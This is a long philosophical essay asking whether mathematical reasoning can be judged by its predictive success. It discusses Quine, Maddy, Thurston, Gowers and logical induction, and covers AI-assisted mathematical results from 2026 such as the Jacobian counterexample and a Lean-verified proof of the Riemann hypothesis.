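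The argument relies on *confirmational holism*, the view that evidence supports or undermines theories as wholes. When Quine's mineralogists heat their pink crystal and smell the gas they expected, the smell supports their guess about the crystal's composition and everything else they used to derive the prediction, including some arithmetic. The argument's conclusion is about what exists, but a success account can adapt it. If successful predictions support the theorems that scientists use, they also suggest that the reasoning behind those theorems is good.

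The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that mathematics earns credit in this way, because evidence supports a hypothesis only against its rivals. Measurements of Mars favour an elliptical orbit over a circular one, but astronomers on both sides use the same arithmetic, so the measurements do not favour that arithmetic over a rival. Scientists also do not blame arithmetic when a prediction fails. If the mineralogists had smelled nothing, they would have questioned their chemistry, and perhaps the thermometer, but not multiplication. Quine's explanation is that changing mathematics would disturb so much of science that people prefer to give up something else. That may be true, but arithmetic gains little support from a test it is never allowed to fail. Charles Parsons adds that Quine's picture leaves out how obvious elementary arithmetic is. A child can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than a physicist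 is of any theory that depends on it.

Penelope Maddy, another philosopher of mathematics, points out that scientists do not believe everything their successful theories assume. For example, they get good predictions by analysing waves as if the water were infinitely deep, and fluids as if matter were continuous, though they do not believe either assumption is true.

These examples matter less to a success account than to a theory of what exists. A defender of a success account can say that assuming infinite depth is a good way to reason about waves because it predicts them well, whether or not it is true. A similar reply is available to the philosopher Hartry Field's claim that science could manage without mathematics. If a bowl contains two apples, three pears and nothing else, logic alone shows that it contains an apple, another apple, a pear, another pear and a third pear. Arithmetic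 gets us to "five pieces of fruit" faster, but we could have worked out the same facts about the bowl without it. Field rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravitation without numbers, in the hope that the rest of science could be rewritten too. If he is right, mathematics is a reliable short cut to predictions, and a defender can credit it for being useful in that way, though only the mathematics that scientists use would earn this credit.

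Many defenders of the indispensability argument now appeal to explanation instead. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and some biologists think these prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators. If a predator has a four-year cycle and starts in step with the cicadas, it meets a 12-year cicada at every emergence but a 13-year cicada only once in 52 years. Alan Baker argues that a fact about prime numbers helps to explain the cicadas' life cycle. Even if he is right, the example supports only some elementary number theory, and does so because the theory helps to explain the life cycle rather than predict it.

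### How much mathematics science needs

Quine accepted that his argument does not cover all mathematics. It can cover some mathematics that has no direct application, if that mathematics helps with other mathematics that is eventually used in physical science. But he called the higher reaches of set theory "mathematical recreation" because he saw no such connection to physical science.

The American logician Solomon Feferman tried to find out how little mathematics science needs. Quine lists him among those who hoped to meet all those needs with *predicative* set theory, in which a set's definition may not refer to a collection that includes that set. Feferman built a predicative system called W, after the mathematician Hermann Weyl. It is strong enough for calculus and much of the more advanced mathematics that physicists use, and Feferman conjectured that it is enough for all the mathematics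 science needs.

W refers to many infinite sets, but it is *conservative* over Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This means that Peano arithmetic proves every statement purely about whole numbers that W proves. Suppose a physicist uses calculus to show that a stone dropped from 10 metres falls for √(20/9.8) seconds, and predicts a time between 1.42 and 1.43 seconds. The numerical part of this prediction amounts to the claim that 142² × 98 is less than 2,000,000 and 143² × 98 is more. The products are 1,976,072 and 2,004,002, so the claim can be confirmed using only whole numbers.

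If Feferman is right, Peano arithmetic can reproduce every such numerical step in science, although its proofs may be much longer. Successful predictions would then give scientists no reason to accept stronger axioms, except as a convenience. Future physics might need more than W, but for now premise 2 looks secure for the hundredth infinity.

In a section of *Pursuit of Truth* on truth in mathematics, Quine is more generous to higher set theory than his word "recreation" suggests. He treats its sentences as true or false because they use the same grammar and vocabulary as applied mathematics, and excluding them would require unnatural rules about what counts as a sentence. The usual axioms leave some of them undecided, such as the *continuum hypothesis*, which holds that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Quine would decide these questions by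 simplicity and economy, as scientists do when they choose between theories. He therefore favours the axiom V = L, which admits only sets that we can build up in stages by explicit definitions. The axiom implies the continuum hypothesis and excludes what he calls "the more gratuitous flights" of set theory.

Maddy objects that set theorists do not argue like this. On Quine's view, they should check how well their axioms fit the rest of science. But when they consider a new axiom, they look at what it does for mathematics and pay no attention to the latest physics. Quine likes V = L because it limits which sets exist, and many set theorists reject it for that reason, since they want set theory to allow as many kinds of set as possible.

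*Indispensability and Naturalism* (Anderson 2001) reports that the philosopher Mark Colyvan replied that Maddy relies on an unsatisfactory conception of *naturalism*, the doctrine that philosophy has no standpoint above science. Naturalism need not mean leaving every practice alone. Quine counted philosophy as part of science, so a philosopher who follows him may ask set theorists to change their methods, just as a statistician may ask biologists to change theirs. But a statistician can usually point to mistaken conclusions that the old methods produced, while Quine objects only that the set theorists are extravagant.

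The difficulty remains even if we call higher set theory a recreation. Suppose two people study the hundredth infinity, and one finds a valid proof while the other makes an elementary mistake. Neither has helped anyone predict anything, so they rank equally by predictive success, although one has clearly reasoned better. People can likewise play chess well or badly, even though it is a game. Quine's remark was about whether these sets exist, and premise 1 does not require that they do.

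### Uses that come later

Another defence is that nobody can know which mathematics will remain useless. Apollonius wrote his treatise on ellipses and related curves around 200 BC, and some 1,800 years later Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse. Differential geometry was well developed before Einstein needed it for general relativity. This is a good reason to fund pure mathematics without demanding applications in advance.

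But actual usefulness does not explain what made a particular proof good. Apollonius's proofs would have been no worse if Mars had moved along some other curve, and readers could recognise their quality long before Kepler. Expected usefulness does not explain it either, because a piece of mathematics' chance of being used depends more on its subject than on the quality of its reasoning. A careless argument about ellipses may well be more likely to help an astronomer than a flawless one about the hundredth infinity.

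A defender can reply by judging the general habit of proving things, as Ramsey judged habits of expecting toadstools to be unwholesome. Engineers regularly rely on proved theorems and very rarely go wrong by doing so. Cantor's method has also been useful outside set theory, for example in Putnam's argument that every forecasting program has a sequence it predicts badly. On this defence, a proof about the hundredth infinity is good because it belongs to a habit with an excellent record.

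This is better, but the defender still has to say which arguments belong to the habit. The early history of calculus shows why that is difficult. To find how fast *x*² grows, Newton's contemporaries increased *x* by a tiny amount *o*, so that *x*² grew by 2*xo* + *o*². They divided by *o* to get 2*x* + *o*, then dropped the *o* and kept 2*x*. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that they had to assume *o* was not zero to divide by it, then assume it was zero to drop it. Astronomers continued to use calculus successfully, and in 1759 Halley's comet reached its closest point to the sun within about a month of the date they had calculated. Nineteenth-century mathematicians replaced the old argument with one about limits, which also gives 2*x*.

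The old argument belonged to one of the most successful habits of thought in history, judged by its record in astronomy. But Berkeley had found a real fault in it, and the later mathematicians were right to repair it. One can reply that the limit argument belongs to a more reliable habit, because it prevents mistakes that the old shortcuts lead to in harder cases. Many of those mistakes are purely mathematical, however, so counting them means judging reasoning by its truth as well as its predictions.

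### Success as the preservation of truth

A defender may be happy to make that change. Schurz and Hertwig justify their basic rule of deduction on the grounds that it preserves truth, and a defender could justify each step in a proof about the hundredth infinity in the same way. The reasoning would then be successful without predicting any observation, and premise 3 would fail because it covers only one kind of success.

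Such an account is a form of reliabilism, since it no longer gives prediction a special role. It also leaves out much of what makes mathematical reasoning good. From "7 is prime" one can validly infer "7 is prime or 8 is prime", then "7 is prime or 8 is prime or 9 is prime", and so on. A simple program could print a million such inferences without a mistake. If truth-preservation were all that mattered, each of these inferences would be as good as any step in Cantor's proof, and the program would be a better reasoner than any mathematician who has ever made an error.

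The formula for cognitive success offers a partial remedy, because it also counts how many of the intended cases a method covers. We could list open problems and give a method one point for each it solves. The program would then score nothing. But someone has to choose the problems and decide how much each is worth. Few people would give equal weight to finding the next prime after a billion and settling the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians usually give a problem more weight because they find it deep or expect to learn from it, and the truth of the answer does not measure either.

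Truth-preservation is no basis for choosing axioms either. The continuum hypothesis can be validly deduced from V = L, and its negation can be just as validly deduced from certain other axioms. Both deductions preserve truth, since their conclusions are true if their axioms are. At most one of these sets of axioms can be true, but each deduction simply assumes its own set.

### What a correct answer can leave out

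Mathematicians may want more than a true answer with a valid proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof caused much controversy. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American geometer William Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why four colours are enough, which they could not learn from the calculation, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared them to beginners with computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want a list of answers.

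Thurston concluded that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He illustrated this understanding with the derivative, which one can think of as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object or the best straight-line approximation near a point. He listed several more ways to think of it and thought that the list had no end. They all lead to the same answers, but each makes different things obvious. For example, thinking of the derivative as a speed makes it easy to see that a car that covers 100 kilometres in an hour must have been going at exactly 100 kilometres an hour at some moment. This is much harder to see from the formal definition.

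*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was answering the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn said that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and from the goal of getting proofs into the written record. They had a point, as one of Thurston's own examples shows. He cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas before anyone could check the details. The details contained a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. The experts understood the main ideas well enough to see that the approach was promising, but not to know whether the proof was complete.

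When computers check the proofs, the gap between knowing that a result is correct and understanding why can be much wider. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the *Jacobian conjecture*, which dates from 1939. His casual post on X became the title of a Monash Lens article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a map always sends different inputs to different outputs when the inputs are close enough together, then it does so however far apart they are.

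Alpöge had found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into three others, and a short calculation shows that it meets the condition for nearby inputs. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last output number is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which for the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, or 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

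The next day the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He had no doubt that the counterexample was correct, but it looked to him like "a massive miracle". A quantity called the Jacobian determinant has to come out as the same non-zero number everywhere. For a typical map of this size, that means that 1,329 coefficients all have to be zero, and there are only 360 numbers to adjust. (Tao gives 1,299 and 120. The first figure seems to be a slip, and the second counts only one of the three polynomials that make up the map.)

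Tao's explanation makes the result much less mysterious. Multiplying *t* − 1 by *t*² − 5*t* + 6 gives (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), but so does multiplying *t* − 2 by *t*² − 4*t* + 3, or *t* − 3 by *t*² − 3*t* + 2. We cannot tell from the cubic alone which of the three pairs produced it, but we can if we also know that the linear factor is close to *t* − 1. As long as the two polynomials have no root in common, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one can therefore send distant pairs to the same result while keeping nearby pairs apart, which is the combination the conjecture ruled out.

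To get a counterexample, Tao still needed a map from three-dimensional space to itself. A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, so he imposed two conditions to reduce the dimensions to three. He then had to show that polynomial formulas could match the remaining pairs of polynomials exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for one of the three possible types of condition. Tao confirmed it by calculation, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, looked for an explanation in the formula itself. They could explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in it, but not their coefficients.

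Tao's digestion of the original counterexample lets a mathematician see why there are three inputs and where such maps might come from. Scoring mathematical reasoning by correct answers gives no credit for this achievement, because the counterexample already earns full marks without it.

### Proving that one understands

The gap between having proofs and understanding them grew much wider in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with computer-checked proofs. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, but she could not read the paper proving it without an AI model,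 which had to gather the main claims from all over the text.

AI can also help make such proofs easier to read. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better written version of the Unique Games proof and got one (Gasarch 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). Gasarch expects people to understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but thinks this will take time.

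The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand what they submit. Its programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems but that their authors don't understand. For the 2027 conference, each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one human author explains the result, its context and the ideas behind the proof. Reviewers still mainly assess the paper. But according to the *Author Video Instructions*, they may reject it solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, so a correct solution to an important problem could be turned down.

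In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a similar proposal for hiring from a group of theory faculty. The group recommends that departments consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly than before how well the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already ask applicants for three papers. The closer testing is a more direct response to AI, because a correct paper used to be better evidence that its author understood it.

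These rules have practical uses, so they do not show that the people behind them value understanding for its own sake. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665, so the committee has good reason to discourage papers that took little effort. It also wants speakers who can answer questions. A department hiring someone for decades wants to know what that person will do next, and understanding is useful evidence about that.

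### Understanding as a means to further results

A defender of the success account can go further and say that understanding only ever matters as a means to more correct results. There are good reasons to agree. Tao's explanation, unlike the bare formula, suggests where to look for other counterexamples. Thinking of derivatives as speeds helps people guess theorems as well as remember them. Understanding also helps to prevent mistakes. Gasarch notes that a computer can check a proof perfectly, yet the theorem it proves may not be the intended one if somebody translated the statement incorrectly. To discover the error, a person or another program has to understand what the statement means.

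This view explains why mathematicians value some kinds of understanding more than others, and it fits most of what happened in 2026. To test it, suppose a machine could answer every mathematical question correctly, choose the most fruitful questions to ask next, and notice all its own mistakes, so that human understanding produced no further results. If understanding were only a means to results, nobody would then have a reason to want to know why four colours are enough.

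That is hard to accept, and Thurston would have rejected it. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his remark that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". Mathematicians now discuss this as a practical question. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich imagine that AI surpasses human mathematicians at essentially every technical task, and explore why human expertise might still be valuable. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (2026), Canonne asks colleagues to decide what theoretical computer science is for, and lists knowledge for its own sake alongside teaching and solving useful problems.

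The imaginary machine suggests that many people value understanding for itself. But people also value beautiful proofs, and few would call an ugly proof irrational. Understanding counts against the success account only if it makes someone's reasoning better, not just more enjoyable.

In at least some cases it does. Suppose two students each write out Cantor's proof without a mistake, but one has memorised it and the other knows why it works. If a teacher asks whether the proof still works for a set with no members, the second student can see that it does, because the empty set has one subset, itself, and no member to pair with it. The first student has to guess. The second student has an ability that the teacher can test by asking more questions, not merely the feeling of understanding that Schurz and Hertwig set aside.

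A defender can therefore try to define mathematical understanding as success over a wide range of related questions, including questions about what would happen if one changed an assumption. This is a reasonable test, and roughly the one a department uses when it questions a candidate at the blackboard. But suppose the candidate answers every question correctly by repeating answers from an AI model, received through a hidden earpiece. If the interviewers found the earpiece, they would stop crediting the candidate with understanding, though they would still mark every answer correct. The defender can reply that the candidate and the model together have the ability, and that the interviewers were wrong only about whose it was. Even so, the interviewers decide which answers are correct by working out what follows from the assumptions, which they cannot learn by observation.

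## Predictions within mathematics

Working out what follows from assumptions can also settle a prediction. Anyone who believes a conjecture expects future calculations to agree with it, and expects that nobody will prove a theorem that contradicts it. A defender of the success account can therefore reply that pure mathematics has its own outcomes, which mathematicians can use to score their expectations. The reply depends on counting a finished calculation or proof as an observation.

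### Sums of two primes

*Goldbach's conjecture* is that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. By 2023 nobody had proved it, but computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians were extremely confident of it. He does not think the confirmed cases are the main reason, since nearly all numbers are far larger than 4 × 10¹⁸ and might behave differently.

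Better evidence comes from counting the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. In many respects the primes look as if they were chosen at random, subject to simple constraints, and this idea leads to precise predictions. For example, if you subtract a prime other than 3 from a multiple of 3, such as 204, the result is never a multiple of 3, so it is more likely to be prime. If you subtract a prime from 202 or 206, the result is a multiple of 3 about half the time. An even multiple of 3 should therefore have about twice as many such sums as the even numbers on either side of it. There are 14 for 204, nine for 202 and seven for 206, and Gowers reports that the full formula is remarkably accurate for large numbers.

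He finds this evidence compelling because the forecasts are precise enough that they could easily have failed, and because they test a general idea about primes that could have failed in many other places. Quine's mineralogists learned something from the smell of their crystal for similar reasons. In cases like this, a mathematician's evidence for an unproved statement can be as good as a chemist's.

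### Patterns that stop

Other patterns hold for a very large number of cases and then fail. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 up to any number greater than 1, those with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, never outnumber those with an odd number. Of the numbers from 1 to 12, for example, seven have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 12) and five have an even number (4, 6, 9, 10, and 1, which has none). Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958. It first fails at 906,150,257, so someone who checked the first 900 million cases would have found it right every time.

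An even longer pattern concerns the number of primes up to *x*, which the function li(*x*) estimates well. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The estimate is too high for every *x* from 2 up to at least 10¹⁹, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. In 1933 his student Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this first happens before *x* reaches about 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 to the power 34. Later mathematicians reduced the bound to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, still far beyond any direct count.

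Littlewood's proof suggests why calculation is so misleading here. The count of primes swings around a level somewhat below the estimate. In his proof, the size of the swings relative to this shortfall grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of *x*, which is 1.3 when *x* is 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 when *x* is 10³¹⁶.

Gowers gives the example of *e* to the power π√163, which begins 262537412640768743.999999999999. One could reasonably guess from the twelve nines that it is a whole number, but the next two digits are 25. He is less worried about the belief that every digit appears equally often in π. Computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of a bias, so any bias would have to begin later, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a proof that one does. A run of successes is therefore stronger evidence when there is some reason to think that the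 cases that can be checked are typical. That reason usually comes from mathematical theory, and checking more cases does not supply it.

### Two conjectures settled in 2026

The *Riemann hypothesis*, from 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single vertical line. The function extends the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + … to complex numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* can never be very far from li(*x*). When *x* is a million, the greatest difference it allows is about 550, and the actual difference is about 130. People had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). In 2023 Gowers still described mathematicians as only "quietly confident" of the hypothesis, which seems sensible given Skewes's result.

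On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, confirming what the computed zeros had suggested.

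Six months earlier, the evidence for another famous conjecture had turned out to be misleading. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among *n* points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did slightly better by rescaling the grid, and conjectured that nobody could do much better. More precisely, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*^1.01, or *n* raised to any other fixed exponent above 1, once *n* was large enough.

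In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model replaced Erdős's grid with points from much richer number systems. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^1.014 pairs. Drawing small arrangements would not have revealed this, because *n*^1.014 doesn't reach twice *n* until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹.

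Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) also explains why experts had believed the conjecture. Gowers, one of the nine, had been impressed by its bold prediction that any set of *n* points must have nearly as many different distances as points. This follows because the points form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and, if the conjecture is true, no distance can occur much more than *n* times. Larry Guth and Nets Katz later proved almost exactly this prediction without using the conjecture. Gowers took their result as a sign that somebody would eventually prove the conjecture too, but the conjecture was false.

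Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks that most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it so consistently. If few people seriously try to refute a conjecture, its survival for decades is only weak evidence that it is true. Bloom considers it unlikely that a mathematician would spend a long time on a disproof, persist with the right number systems and also know the theory needed to complete it, all of which the model did.

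### Axioms judged by their consequences

The logician Kurt Gödel thought that even the axioms of mathematics could earn acceptance through their consequences. Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, quotes Gödel describing an axiom's success as "fruitfulness in consequences", especially "verifiable" ones, which people can also prove without the axiom, though with more difficulty. Gödel thought an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it at least as they accept a well-established physical theory.

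The American set theorist Donald A. Martin described an example in "Mathematical Evidence", a chapter published in 1998, involving games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever. A rule fixed in advance specifies which infinite sequences are wins for the first player, and the rest are wins for the second. The game is *determined* if one player has a winning strategy, a way of choosing moves that wins whatever the other player does. Suppose the first player wins if her first number is larger than her opponent's. This game is determined, because the opponent can always win by naming a larger number. Under complicated rules, it is far from obvious that either player has a winning strategy. Maddy's *Believing the Axioms II* notes that even the staunchest supporters of a strong determinacy axiom deny having any direct intuition that it is true.

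In the 1960s Martin discovered a surprising consequence of determinacy. One infinite sequence *can compute* another if a program that can look up any term of the first can work out every term of the second. For any property of sequences that depends only on what they can compute, if the corresponding game is determined, there is a sequence *s* such that either every sequence that can compute *s* has the property, or none does.

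In the proof, the first player wins if the sequence the two players produce has the property. Suppose she has a winning strategy, written as a sequence *s*, and her opponent plays the terms of any sequence *x* that can compute *s*, in order. The sequence they produce contains *x* in every second place, so it can compute *x*. *x* can also compute the sequence they produce, because it can compute her moves from *s*. The two sequences can therefore compute exactly the same things. Since she wins, the one they produce has the property, and so does *x*. If her opponent has the winning strategy instead, the same argument shows that no sequence that can compute his strategy has the property.

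Martin expected to refute determinacy with this result. He knew many properties of the right kind and went through them looking for an exception. Each time, he could prove determinacy's prediction from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In 1970 he proved that if there is a *measurable cardinal*, an infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists, then all games with *Borel* rules are determined. Borel rules are a large class that includes most rules one would naturally write down. According to *A Brief History of Determinacy*, he proved that these games are determined using ZFC alone in 1974. Martin later published another proof from ZFC, which *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2025) follows closely in a form that a computer can check.

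This gave the stronger axiom some support. Suppose that in 1970 a mathematician was 50% confident that measurable cardinals exist, and thought that Borel games had a 60% chance of being determined if they do not. When the 1974 proof appeared, her confidence should have risen to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%. But every axiom system that includes ZFC has the same consequence, including ZFC with V = L, Quine's favourite axiom, which contradicts the existence of measurable cardinals. The proof was evidence for measurable cardinals only because their supporters had a reason to expect the result before anybody could derive it from ZFC. It would not have been evidence to someone who already knew everything that follows from ZFC.

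False axioms can also have true consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* recounts that in 1979 Hugh Woodin proved the determinacy of a wider class of games by assuming that some extraordinarily large infinities exist. Most of these assumptions contradict the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC, and there is now reason to think they are inconsistent on their own. Set theorists later derived the same result from much weaker assumptions. An inconsistent theory implies every statement, so some of its predictions must be true.

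Set theorists have an advantage over physicists, who can never show that only one theory fits their data. Woodin proved that any theory with certain attractive consequences about definable sets of real numbers must also imply a particular determinacy axiom. Pluralists, who think that several incompatible axiom systems are equally legitimate, accept the theorem but regard attractive consequences as a practical reason to work with an axiom, not as evidence that it is true. Ramsey similarly refused to count the comforts of believing in hell in favour of that belief.

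Set theory also leads to a forecast about the physical world. In a panel discussion by Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, John Steel points out that if ZFC is consistent, nobody will prove a contradiction from it in the next twenty years. This gives Cantor's higher infinities an observable consequence of a kind. However, Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it remains so whether one adds the continuum hypothesis or its negation, so both additions lead to the same forecast. Steel also considers someone who accepts all the forecasts of a strong axiom but declines to assert the axiom. He compares this to believing that the world began five minutes ago, and considers it an odd way of asserting the axiom unless the person hopes to find a better tool for making the forecasts. No record of forecasts could decide between this person and someone who asserts the axiom, because both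 accept the same forecasts.

### Uncertainty about what logic has settled

The mathematician who gave Borel determinacy a 60% chance broke the laws of probability if she accepted ZFC. Those laws require certainty about everything that follows logically from what one is certain of. Ramsey remarked in 1926 that partial belief in an undecided mathematical statement can be right even though formal logic allows only certainty. Philosophers and computer scientists now use the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty about a statement that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out.

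For example, if you have no time to calculate the digit of π in position 10²⁰, it seems sensible to give a 10% chance that it is 7. A perfectly coherent reasoner would say 0% or 100%, but you could not know which without calculating the digit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes more generally that estimates made with limited computing power cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. The statistician I. J. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities" in 1977.

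Gowers suggests that when mathematicians call a statement probably true, they mean that there is probably a reason for it to be true. He connects truth to reasons through a "no-miracle" principle, under which a surprising and natural statement will not be true unless it is true for a reason. This principle explains why people are confident about π, but it does not determine what probabilities they should assign.

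### A market in mathematical statements

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such numbers in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that sets a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical statement every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents can be read as a 75% probability. A separate process publishes a growing list of theorems.

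Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. They must be fast, meaning that their running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. We value a trader's holdings under every combination of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings could grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The *logical induction criterion* is that no fast trader exploits the market.

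*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem that some program can compute prices that meet the criterion, whatever process publishes the theorems. Roughly, the program gives each trader a limited budget, combines all their orders, and looks for prices at which the combined orders could gain almost nothing. If the combined orders would buy a share, the program raises its price, and if they would sell it, the program lowers the price. Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices.

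Suppose that on day *n* the market prices the statement that the digit of π in position 10*ⁿ* is 7. The positions grow so quickly that fast traders presumably cannot calculate the digits in time, though the list of theorems eventually settles each one. If the price is 15 cents and one digit in ten is a 7, a trader can profit by selling shares. It gains 15 cents per share nine times out of ten and loses 85 cents otherwise, for an average gain of 5 cents.

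To limit its losses, the trader can start with $10, never risk more than 1% of what it has, and wait for each bet to settle before making the next. In ten typical bets it loses 1% once and gains 0.18% nine times, so its money doubles about every 1,200 bets. After 12,000 bets it would have about $10,000, and its gains would continue to grow without limit. A market that meets the criterion therefore cannot charge 15 cents forever or keep returning to that price. By a similar argument, it cannot keep charging 5 cents. As long as the 7s look random to every fast trader, the price has to approach 10 cents.

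Market prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a fast program lists one provable statement for each day, but the proofs take much longer to find. If the market kept underpricing the statements, a trader could profit by buying shares in each as it appeared. The prices must therefore approach $1 as the list goes on, often long before the proofs arrive. In this sense, someone can reason well about unproved statements by learning from the proofs of earlier ones.

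All these guarantees concern the long run. We could replace the market's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still meet the criterion, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days. Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule had the same weakness. *ARCHES* adds that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The regret bound for meta-induction at least applies after any number of rounds.

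Reasoners also have to make choices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent by how it treats hypotheses that recommend an option and predict its reward. Roughly, a rational agent tests every hypothesis it can compute efficiently infinitely often, and follows those that correctly predict high rewards. Suppose that each day you can take either 15 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is 7. If a hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts 50 cents, following it will earn you about 10 cents on average. You therefore learn to take the 15 cents almost every time, apart from occasional tests, without calculating any digits. The theory is also meant for games in which other players predict the agent, where assuming that the agent knows every logical truth can lead to contradictions. It describes how such agents come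 to behave over time and does not tell someone how to choose today.

### Who settles the bets

Logical induction comes close to what a defender of the success account needs, because it evaluates beliefs about pure mathematics by how well they predict later results. But those results are theorems, and logical induction takes the process that publishes them as given. If that process included a false axiom, the prices logical induction assigns to the axiom's false consequences would approach $1 just as reliably as its prices for true theorems.

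The checks on the Riemann proof show how much work it can take to decide that an outcome has occurred. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) answers four questions from a post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written eight days before. Buzzard wanted to know if the Lean version of the hypothesis means the same as the ordinary one, if the files compile, if the theorem they establish is really that version, and if the proof exploits a bug in Lean's checker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. Computer checking can still leave some of the work to human judgement. The formal version of the unit distance disproof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes two earlier theorems, whose statements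 people compared with the original sources by hand.

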